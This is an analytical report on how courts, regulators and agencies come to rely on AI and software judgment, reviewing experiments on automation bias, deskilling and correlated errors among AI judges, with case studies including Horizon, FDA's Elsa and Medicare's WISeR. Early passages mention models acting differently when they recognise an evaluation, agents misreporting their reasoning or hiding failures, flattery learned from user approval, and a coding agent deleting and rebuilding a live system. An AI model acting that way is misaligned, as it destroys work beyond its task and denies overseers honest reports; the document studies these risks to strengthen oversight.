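Some differences favour AI. A model has no salary or prospect of promotion and can't be furloughed, so managers can't threaten it as they could threaten Boeing's designees. But its developer has commercial interests, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred models that flattered them. A developer that trains a model on users' approval could therefore bias it toward the client without any individual employee choosing to. AI could also make it easier for companies to seek a lenient assessment. A plant in Gujarat had to find and hire a lenient auditor, whereas a manufacturer could put the same question to an AI in 20 ways in an afternoon and submit the most favourable answer.

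AI's biggest advantage is that it is much easier to test. A regulator could give a human designee 30 designs with planted flaws, but that is too few to detect a small decline. A designee whose true detection rate had slipped from 90% to 88% would still find 27 or more of the flaws about half the time. A model could quickly review 3,000 flawed designs, and if its true detection rate were 88%, it would reach 90% in fewer than one in a thousand such tests. A tester can also have the model audit the same accounts twice, once for the company and once for an investor, with no memory of the first audit. Researchers studying human auditors had to compare two separate groups.

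These tests measure only how well a model finds the flaws that the testers thought of. A model that knows it is being watched may also behave differently, and Chin and colleagues mention that Meta's safety policy lists the ability to recognise an evaluation among the things that could make a model harder to control. A regulator benefits from the tests only if it can run them itself. If the developer designs them, runs them and reports the results, the regulator is still relying on the party it regulates.

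AI can also be more dangerous than human designees because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Boeing had about 1,500 designees, and one of them twice asked good questions about MCAS. Fifteen hundred copies of one model would be much less likely to include one that asked questions the others didn't. Suppose a model misses 100 of 1,000 flaws. A second checker with the same miss rate but unrelated errors would miss about ten of those 100, while a closely related model might miss 80. Shared errors are easier to repair, since one update can correct every copy, but someone has to discover them first.

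Speed is a further problem. If an AI produces 2,000 findings a day and a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each, one reviewer can cover 32 in eight hours, or 1.6%. Review may also come too late. Bollinger and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident in which Amazon's cloud business gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

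Most seriously, a model may have acquired aims that nobody chose. Developers train models toward goals they can measure, but a model can learn to pursue something other than what they wanted, which researchers call misalignment. A human designee's motives are more familiar, so an investigator knows to ask about pay and promotion. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own reasoning or conceal failures. If a misaligned model ever worked against the institution that used it, the drift would have helped a conspirator that nobody had recruited and that had not needed to infiltrate the institution.

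On balance, AI looks like a better checker than a human designee if an independent body chooses the AI, tests it on problems with known answers and keeps staff who can recognise a mistake. Otherwise, its advantages mostly benefit whoever runs the model, while the shared errors and the speed remain.

### What legal authority is worth

Some people hope that human institutions, working with trustworthy AI, could successfully resist misaligned systems. Courts, regulators and governments can freeze a company's money, send in the police or order the company to switch off a model. Most people would accept their right to do so, which gives them an important advantage over a misaligned AI that has no such standing.

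But an institution has to decide when to use these powers and against whom. Although the FAA had the authority in 2016 to refuse to certify the 737 MAX, it did not use that authority against MCAS because its staff did not understand what MCAS could do. A misaligned AI system could take advantage of similar ignorance without having to defeat the institution. It could supply the institution's advice or persuade it to distrust a better adviser. The institution's legitimacy would then make the bad decision more effective, because people would obey it.

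Trustworthy AI helps only if the institution can tell which AI is trustworthy. When two systems disagree, officials who can't follow either argument might choose the more fluent system, or the one that has been right about easier questions. They would do better with a test whose result doesn't depend on either system. For example, a regulator's own simulator session could have settled how quickly pilots react to MCAS. The institution needs some people who know which test to run, and enough time to run it before acting, but it doesn't need to match its advisers in every field.

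### Four predictions

If the pattern carries over, four things should be true of institutions that rely on AI judgment.

1. *Reviewers accept too much.* People who check an AI's output should approve errors that they would have avoided had they done the work alone. It would count against the argument if they caught most of the AI's errors, including when they were busy and the AI was usually right.

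2. *Skills decline.* People who have used AI for months should do worse without it than they did before. A decline matters for oversight only if it affects skills that reviewers need, so forgetting how to format a report would not count.

3. *AI checkers share blind spots.* Two AI checkers, especially of the same family, should miss the same flaws considerably more often than they would if their errors were unrelated. Hard problems defeat human checkers together too, so the fair comparison is with pairs of people, or of unrelated models, on the same problems.

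4. *Retained review shrinks over time.* The share of decisions that a person examines independently should fall over the years, even if the official rules still require human review. Institutions that kept the share steady, or raised it after finding errors, would be strong evidence against drift. The first three effects could appear in an experiment that lasts a few months, but this one requires records of what institutions did over years.

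## Experiments on people and models that check AI output

Researchers who test the first three predictions know which answers are wrong, so they can count how many of them a checker lets through, which an institution can seldom do.

### Following wrong advice

Early tests on public decisions found little automation bias. In one experiment, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and they were no more inclined to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In a second experiment, participants were more inclined to accept a forecast of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether an algorithm or a human expert had made it. *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) found that police officers were also selective. They followed AI recommendations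 that matched their own professional intuition, and explanations did not increase their trust. This selectivity gives reviewers some protection against a faulty machine, but only when their first impression is right.

Later experiments planted errors in the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 on 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half saw unaltered recommendations, and the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Graders who did not know which group each physician was in gave the first group's reasoning an average score of 84.9% and the second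 group's 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

Both groups saw sound advice in the other three cases. If the groups scored equally on those cases, the errors lowered physicians' scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. Yet only about 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians made mistakes they would have avoided alone. Some of the gap may come from missing out on good advice. It also doesn't show that the course was useless, because everyone in the trial was trained, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis.

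Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a bigger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. This experiment also compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, rather than wrong suggestions with none.

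In a smaller experiment, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases, once with AI and once without. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. The AI had flagged nothing, and the readers overlooked cancers they could otherwise have found. A regulator that uses a model to search safety documents for contradictions would face the same risk whenever the model found none. However, the researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong, and ten readers is a very small sample.

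Other experiments report much smaller effects, partly because they count differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. Wrong AI advice made them abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 readings, or 7%, but the 560 include readings in which the AI was right. Correct advice led them to fix a mistake in 29 readings, so the changes of mind did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more common, but it made the resulting estimates worse.

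The best evidence against the first prediction comes from a randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI was right in almost 98% of 5,264 readings, a rate at which one would expect pathologists' attention to lapse. In 12 of the 120 readings it got wrong, pathologists did worse because they adopted its error. That is 0.2% of all readings but a tenth of the AI's errors. Pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they may have got some of those readings wrong on their own.

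*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines what makes a wrong answer persuasive. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answers and cited sources and could change their own answers. The researchers planted no errors. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of them.

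Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought that none of the AI's sources supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. These groups are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so someone who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read its sources generously. Still, a regulator should not assume that requiring an AI to cite evidence for every finding will help its staff catch more mistakes.

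People who check AI output accept some errors that they would have avoided alone, but the share varies a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias depends on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. The bias may not depend much on whether the adviser is a machine. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

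### Working without the AI again

The main evidence that people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had begun using AI to detect adenomas. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Before the introduction, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). Afterwards they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of those 648 procedures.

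This was an observational study, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the fall. Sánchez mentions seasonal variation, longer trends and a different mix of patients. The mix matters a lot because patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found lower detection after the AI was introduced, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

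The fall could also more easily be due to chance than the published margin of error suggests. The published range, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, is exactly what a standard calculation gives if it treats the 1,443 procedures as independent. But 19 doctors performed all of them, and if a few of those doctors had a poor three months for some other reason, that could explain a good part of the fall.

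Fortune (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and speculated that overreliance on AI was part of the cause. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said there were several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully when the AI was off because they were used to it directing their attention. A regulator with the same problem would need to know whether skill or effort had declined, since a reminder might quickly restore effort, but lost skill takes practice to rebuild.

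Sánchez's search found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss. Research on colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues seems to be evidence against it. An editorial on that research, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a reassuring signal. The second prediction therefore has weak support. A better test would randomly assign half of a group of centres to use AI, then have the doctors at all the centres examine the same recorded procedures without AI a year later.

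### How one model judges another

A language model acting as a judge is typically given a question and another model's answer, and marks the answer right or wrong. Sometimes it is given two answers and picks the better one. Researchers use the verdicts to rank models, and developers use them to train and test new ones. The judge often has no answer key, so it has to rely on what it learned in training.

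A model that judges another model's answers will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason, particularly models from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't give credit for a correct answer that it believes is wrong.

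Some models also seem to prefer their own work. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text and found that all of them favoured their own output, Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly and GPT-4o only a little. Models in the Qwen family also mostly favoured one another. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which examined the results of an earlier experiment, found that models shared a preference for model-written text and had no detectable extra preference for their own. If that holds more widely, an institution could not remove the bias by choosing a judge from a different developer.

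In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured similarity by comparing models' mistakes. Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because two accurate models agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Their measure corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

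Suppose two models each get 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also factors in each model's confidence and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Nine models then judged a larger set of models' written answers to questions from a difficult test. The researchers had also given those models the questions as multiple choice, so they knew roughly how accurate each one was. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, though the small model had scored 41% on multiple choice. It marked 67% of a Llama model's answers correct, though that model had scored 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled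 their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This doesn't prove that the similarity caused the higher marks, because proving it would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, which nobody knows how to do well.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same in more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random.

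### Several judges, few independent opinions

Most of those models are now old. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each judge picked the better answer in 400 pairs. On average they matched the answer key 92% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean that the errors were unrelated and 1 that they were identical. The paper converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the correlation:

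equivalent judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges (3 / 2.12). A majority vote among them was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than the average judge. Using top models from different companies did not by itself help much, because their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.

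Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of this. Suppose the key is wrong for 4% of the pairs, and each judge independently misjudges 4%. Where the key is wrong, the judges will nearly always appear to be wrong together, so their measured errors will have a correlation of about 0.46 even though their real mistakes are unrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that errors in the key made little difference. But they tested this on weaker judges that were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few errors in the key would have mattered less.

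*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) also tested recent models but found much less overlap in their errors. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether AI agents had met a list of requirements. On average, 16% of their errors overlapped in research tasks and 21% in coding tasks. If two judges were each wrong on 30% of the items at random, about 18% of their combined errors would overlap, so these figures could be close to chance. The models also erred in different directions. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to invent requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. Judges may share fewer errors when they have to decide how strictly to read a rule than when they all lack the same fact.

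A majority vote of several models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a user without the answers would not have known which one to believe.

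The third prediction also involved a comparison with people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closest to making that comparison. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o and of Claude and Gemini models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. However, the human range comes from earlier research on other questions, and the models are not recent.

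Adding a judge that makes different mistakes might help, even if it makes more of them. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to six leading ones, which doubled the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel was more accurate than the trio from three companies on a set of safety questions (71.3% versus 68.0%), but less accurate on the original 400 pairs (91.5% versus 93.3%). An institution would have to test both panels on problems with known answers to find out which was more accurate for its own purpose.

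*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on a task closer to real checking. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a leading model from another developer found 56.7%. But two reviews by the other developer's model did nearly as well, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap model from another developer was no better than Claude. Even the best pair missed more than 40% of the errors. Song could not verify some records of the same-model reviews, so the exact figures are uncertain.

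*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) used AI models to check other models' answers to mathematics problems. As the models being checked improved, the checker missed a larger share of their remaining errors, and the system's own performance figures did not show this. One stronger checker missed fewer errors, but it rejected 46% of the answers although only 39% were wrong.

### When people and AI did better together

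AI often makes people more accurate. But accuracy justifies keeping a human reviewer only if the person and the AI together are more accurate than the AI alone.

| Task | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Diagnosing complex written cases with GPT-4 (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women screened (MASAI) | 5.0 | 6.4 | Not tested |
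| Colonoscopies that found an adenoma (Repici and colleagues) | 40.4% | 54.8% | Not tested |

The 87.5% follows from the decision counts that Chanda and colleagues report, and the last three rows come from trials that Sánchez reviews. Two trials give a figure for the AI alone, and the person and AI together did not beat it in either one. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar result from a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues. Doctors improved whether they got the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, but they did not clearly beat the AI alone.

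In the dermatology experiment, the physician, the AI or both were right in 94% of the decisions, so a physician who always knew which to believe would have done much better than either alone. Suppose every physician had used the citations to choose, accepting the AI's answer when a source seemed to support it and otherwise keeping their own. They would have been right about 84% of the time, which is less often than if they had accepted every answer the AI gave.

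MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, is the strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together. It randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to either AI-supported reading or the standard reading by two radiologists. The AI-supported readers found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work. Women in that group were also no more likely to develop a cancer between screenings, which suggests that AI-supported reading did not miss many cancers that the standard reading would have caught. The trial had no AI-only group, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI.

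Sánchez suggests that AI helps more in screening than in general diagnosis because its output is easier to check there. In colonoscopy, AI marks a spot on an image and the doctor looks there. A language model gives a diagnosis, which can take as much thought to check as to reach unaided. This explanation is plausible, but no trial has tested it. If it is right, a regulator would do better to ask an AI for the page where two safety documents conflict than for an opinion on whether an aircraft is safe.

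The order of work may also matter. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI if they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Making reviewers commit to an answer first would reduce this deference, but it would also lose much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but made no difference to those of specialists. Since experience can help people catch AI errors, the people who gain most from AI may also be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

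### What short experiments leave out

Most of these experiments lasted a few hours, and the AI was wrong far more often than a useful product would be. The physicians in Pakistan faced errors in half their cases. A reviewer who handles 50 cases a day, with an AI that is wrong in one of every 1,000, would see an error about once every 20 working days. Attention might decline much further then than in an afternoon with 12 errors in 40 mammograms. But professionals who are accountable for their mistakes may be more careful than volunteers judging invented cases.

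Institutions can learn from their errors in ways that participants in experiments usually can't. A hospital that notices doctors following bad advice from its software can change the software, retrain its staff or have a second person repeat some of the work. It can also weaken review by giving each reviewer twice as many cases. In an experiment, the researchers fix the number of reviewers and the time they have, and no participant can decide that human review is no longer worth paying for.

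A reviewer may spend a year learning which mistakes a model tends to make, and then its developer may replace it with one that makes different mistakes. Several of the trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Newer models have long since surpassed these and make fewer errors, but people may find the remaining errors harder to spot.

Even MASAI, which followed women until their next screening, measured how many cancers the clinics found and missed, but not what health services do with a 44% saving in reading time. They could use the saved time to give radiologists regular practice without the AI, or train fewer radiologists.

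## Public bodies that rely on AI and software judgment

No public body has used language models for long enough to show how decades of reliance would affect it. The closest completed case is the British Post Office, which relied for that long on Horizon, a system that was ordinary accounting software, not AI. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by the former judge Sir Wyn Williams, estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people in cases based on Horizon evidence.

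### Horizon

The Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches in 1999. The software recorded every transaction and worked out how much cash and stock a branch should have. If the branch had less, the postmaster who ran it had to pay the difference. Horizon gave postmasters no way to dispute a figure, and if they complained to the helpline, the Post Office still treated the shortfall as a debt. It prosecuted many postmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

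Some of the shortfalls existed only in the software. A High Court judge found 25 bugs that could affect branch accounts, and evidence that 22 had done so with lasting effect, according to the Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021). Fujitsu, the supplier, could also change a branch's records without telling the postmaster, and the change would look as if the postmaster had made it.

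Until 2000, anyone who used a computer record as evidence in an English criminal court had to show that the computer had been working properly. Courts now presume that it was unless someone shows that it may not have been, according to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had recommended dropping the old rule. The Solicitors Journal reported that the Post Office had also argued for the change. There was a sensible case for dropping the rule, since proving that every machine worked would slow down routine prosecutions. But the change left postmasters to show that Horizon was faulty when Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence.

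Fujitsu kept logs of known errors and a record of every keystroke. The Post Office had a contractual right to the error logs, but the Court of Appeal knew of no case among the 42 before it in which the Post Office had disclosed them. When the defence in one case asked for Horizon data, staff objected to the cost in internal memos, because the contract limited how many requests the Post Office could make each year.

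Prosecutors relied instead on the supplier's assurances. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu employee, wrote in several statements, "I fully believe that Horizon will accurately record all data." In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, wrote that Jenkins had known of at least two bugs and not mentioned them.

Even if Horizon usually worked, that would have been poor evidence against a particular postmaster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 15,000 branches each close their accounts 12 times a year, and that the software creates a false shortfall in one of every 1,000 statements. That makes 180 false shortfalls a year. If thefts cause another 100 real ones, almost two-thirds of all shortfalls are false, although the software is right 99.9% of the time. The same problem arises with any system that flags rare wrongdoing, including an AI that looks for fraudulent benefit claims.

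The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports more than 900 convictions of postmasters between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. Better accounting could have caused the rise by exposing more theft. In August 2010 Rod Ismay, the Post Office's head of branch accounting, cited the record of prosecutions as evidence that the postmasters were guilty and Horizon was sound. But courts had convicted people partly by presuming that Horizon worked, so the convictions could not confirm that it did.

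In his report, Ismay also considered an independent review and rejected it, partly because "any perception that [Post Office Limited] doubts its own systems" would halt every prosecution and raise questions about past ones. The more decisions an institution bases on a system, the more it stands to lose by finding out that the system is wrong, a danger that theories of drift tend to miss. An agency with five years of AI-assisted approvals would have a similar reason not to examine the AI too closely.

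### Concealment and correction

People at the Post Office also withheld evidence. In 2010 an official responsible for disclosure marked an article about Horizon's reliability as sensitive because the defence could use it to blame the software. In August 2013 Clarke wrote that he had been told that someone had ordered staff to destroy the minutes of a meeting about Horizon's faults. The inquiry found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could produce false data, and that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known. It concluded that, for practical purposes, the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate."

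The Horizon case therefore involved both drift and deception. The change in the law and the limit on data requests were decisions made for ordinary reasons, but together they made the software very hard to challenge. Concealment then allowed the errors to continue. Even the old rule might not have saved the postmasters, because a court could have accepted a statement like Jenkins's as proof that the computer worked. They needed someone independent to compare the disputed accounts with Fujitsu's keystroke records.

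Correction took almost 25 years. Postmasters complained almost as soon as the system arrived, and the magazine Computer Weekly reported on the problems in 2009. The High Court ruled against the Post Office in 2019. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more with a single law in May 2024. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation when the inquiry reported in 2025. Nigel Railton, the Post Office's chair, later wrote in *We apologise unreservedly* that payments had exceeded £1.2 billion.

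The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry had published only the first of its six volumes by mid-November 2026. That volume concentrated on the harm to postmasters and on compensation, and left the detailed evidence of who knew what for later. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026), published in July, Williams wrote that the other five volumes were still "some months away."

The presumption that computers work also remained in place after the scandal. Members of the House of Lords were still urging the government to change it in March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). One of them, Baroness Kidron, argued that the presumption would make people distrust the law now that AI systems routinely invent information.

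### Drafting safety rules with Gemini

The US Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, plans to draft regulations with a version of Google's language model Gemini. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported that the department wants to write rules faster, since a complex one can take months or years. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told staff that Gemini could produce a proposed rule in minutes or seconds. The department wants complete drafts ready for White House review within 30 days. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that the department did not need a perfect rule and wanted one that was "good enough" (Undark, 2026).

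According to *Wildly irresponsible*, a follow-up article, the department expects Gemini to do 80% to 90% of the writing, with staff eventually left to monitor "AI-to-AI interactions." If that happens, officials will have reduced human review deliberately rather than through drift. The draft at the demonstration lacked text that the law requires, according to AutoConnectedCar's *USDOT Plans on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Write Regulations* (2026). A slightly weak safety requirement would be much harder to spot than missing text, which a lawyer would quickly notice.

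Slow rule-making can be dangerous too, and MMS's rules lagged behind deepwater drilling. But writing rules faster would have helped with the pressure test at Macondo only if someone at the agency had known what counted as a passing result.

Google has an interest in selling Gemini to the government. Its parent company, Alphabet, also owns most of Waymo, whose driverless cars must meet the department's safety rules. There is no sign that Google has tried to influence a draft, and most transport rules have nothing to do with Waymo. But if the department used Gemini to draft rules for driverless cars, it would be relying on a model from a company with a stake in those rules. That would resemble MMS's reliance on the American Petroleum Institute, although Google does not choose what the department asks Gemini to write.

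### Elsa at the Food and Drug Administration

In June 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, launched Elsa, a language model that runs on Google Cloud and helps staff read, summarise and write. They use it to review plans for clinical trials, speed up scientific reviews and choose factories to inspect. Law360 reported that Martin Makary, then head of the agency, said the first AI-assisted review had dramatically cut the time needed and that the reviewer "loved it."

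*FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that some employees called Elsa accurate and helpful, while others described wrong answers. The following month, six current and former officials told CNN that Elsa had cited studies that do not exist, according to PharmExec (2025). One of them said that anything staff lacked the time to check was "unreliable." The need for checking limits how much time Elsa can save, because a summary is useful to a reviewer only if checking it takes less time than reading the original.

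Agency officials said Elsa could not invent information if staff used it on a library of documents, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The AI researcher James Zou disagreed, telling BioSpace that models can invent things even when they summarise documents. BioSpace's *FDA's AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality* reported that reviewers are supposed to check the citations and make sure the sources are trustworthy, but that it was unclear whether the agency had a good way to measure Elsa's accuracy.

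Checking citations would catch an invented study but not a relevant one that Elsa had left out. In the British experiment, breast-screening readers similarly missed cancers that their AI had not flagged. To find omissions, the agency would have to give some reviewers the full documents without Elsa's summary and compare the results.

FDA staff could choose whether to use Elsa when it launched, which OECD's *FDA's Elsa AI Tool Fabricates Studies, Raising Drug Approval Safety Concerns* (2025) lists as one of the safeguards. By May 2026 the agency had released version 4.0. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026), it added custom agents, document generation and data analysis, and a new platform combines more than 40 sources of data on applications. The newer version may well make fewer mistakes, but it also does more of the work in which a reviewer might have noticed something odd. A tool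 can also remain officially optional after staff have come to depend on it to manage their workloads.

### AI on both sides of a reactor licence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has an AI tool called SimplifAI that retrieves and generates text for licensing and oversight. According to the NRC's inventory of its AI uses, the tool is meant to speed up decisions and protect against the loss of knowledge when staff leave. A presidential order gives the agency 18 months to decide applications for new reactors, as Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025) reported.

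The worry about losing staff is reasonable, and a search tool can help new engineers find what their predecessors wrote. But it can't recover what those predecessors never wrote down, such as which parts of an application tend to go wrong. SimplifAI would do more harm than good if it led the NRC to think the people who left no longer needed replacing.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is moving fairly carefully. Its chief data officer, Basia Sall, told FedScoop (2026) that adopting AI too fast "would actually set us back." The NRC still plans to test AI agents and use AI in licensing and inspections in 2026.

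Applicants are starting to use AI as well. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026), which promotes nuclear power, announced a successful test of tools from Microsoft and Everstar. Everstar's tool, Gordian, drafted part of a licence application from safety documents that human experts had written. The department wants AI to write the drafts and experts to refine and review them, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing*. Gordian cites its sources, which makes its work easier to check. But in an earlier experiment, dermatologists were more likely to accept an AI's wrong answer when they thought a citation supported it.

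Both suppliers want licences to come faster. Everstar's chief executive spoke of "working together to accelerate regulatory review and commercialization," ExecutiveGov reported. Microsoft, which also has a product in the NRC's inventory, is looking for more electricity for its data centres. Gordian also draws on the NRC's public document library, so an outdated assumption there could enter both the application and the review, even if different models write and review the application. The regulator might then see agreement between the two as a good sign.

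The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that generative AI will introduce mistakes into a process where operators must show they can control a reactor's risks. Its evidence on accuracy is about language models in general, and newer models are more accurate. The point about showing control is harder to answer, because engineers learn about a reactor's weaknesses partly by writing its safety analysis, much as FAA engineers learned about aircraft by doing routine checks. If a company's engineers only correct an AI's draft, they may know less about the reactor they have to run. Having experts write the underlying analysis, as they did in the test, avoids much of this problem.

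The largest claimed benefit, a saving of 65% of review time and up to 77% of labour, appears in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026), a set of slides about a system for exchanges between applicants and reviewers. The slides also extend the savings to all federal paperwork, at almost 1% of US economic output, so the figures look more like a projection than the result of a trial. They also measure only time and labour, and a reviewer could save the same amount of time by looking for fewer problems.

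### Medicare's paid reviewers

Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a pilot called WISeR on January 1, 2026. In six states, private technology companies use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments before Medicare pays for them. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, plans to run the pilot through 2031. It aims to reduce waste, which it estimates at 25% of all health spending.

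The contractors have a direct financial interest in their decisions. They can earn a share of the savings, including when they refuse a request, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. CMS believes this will encourage them to decide correctly the first time rather than to refuse more requests. It will monitor refusals, and can reduce a contractor's payments or remove it from the pilot, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Ensemble's *The WISeR Model* states that a licensed clinician must also review every refusal before the contractor issues it.

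How well these safeguards work depends on how often CMS detects wrongful refusals. In a hypothetical case, a contractor paid 10% of the savings would earn $500 by refusing a $5,000 treatment. If CMS detected one wrongful refusal in 20, each detected refusal would have to cost the contractor $10,000 to cancel out the gain. The German banks had a similar incentive, and supervisors' reviews of their models did not prevent the bias. The clinician's review is a useful check, but it would be more convincing if CMS chose and paid the clinicians and had other clinicians repeat a random sample of their decisions.

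WISeR has one big advantage over aircraft or reactor safety because patients and their doctors know straight away when treatment is refused, so wrongful refusals should produce complaints within weeks. Wrongful approvals are less likely to produce complaints, but the contractors have little reason to approve too much.

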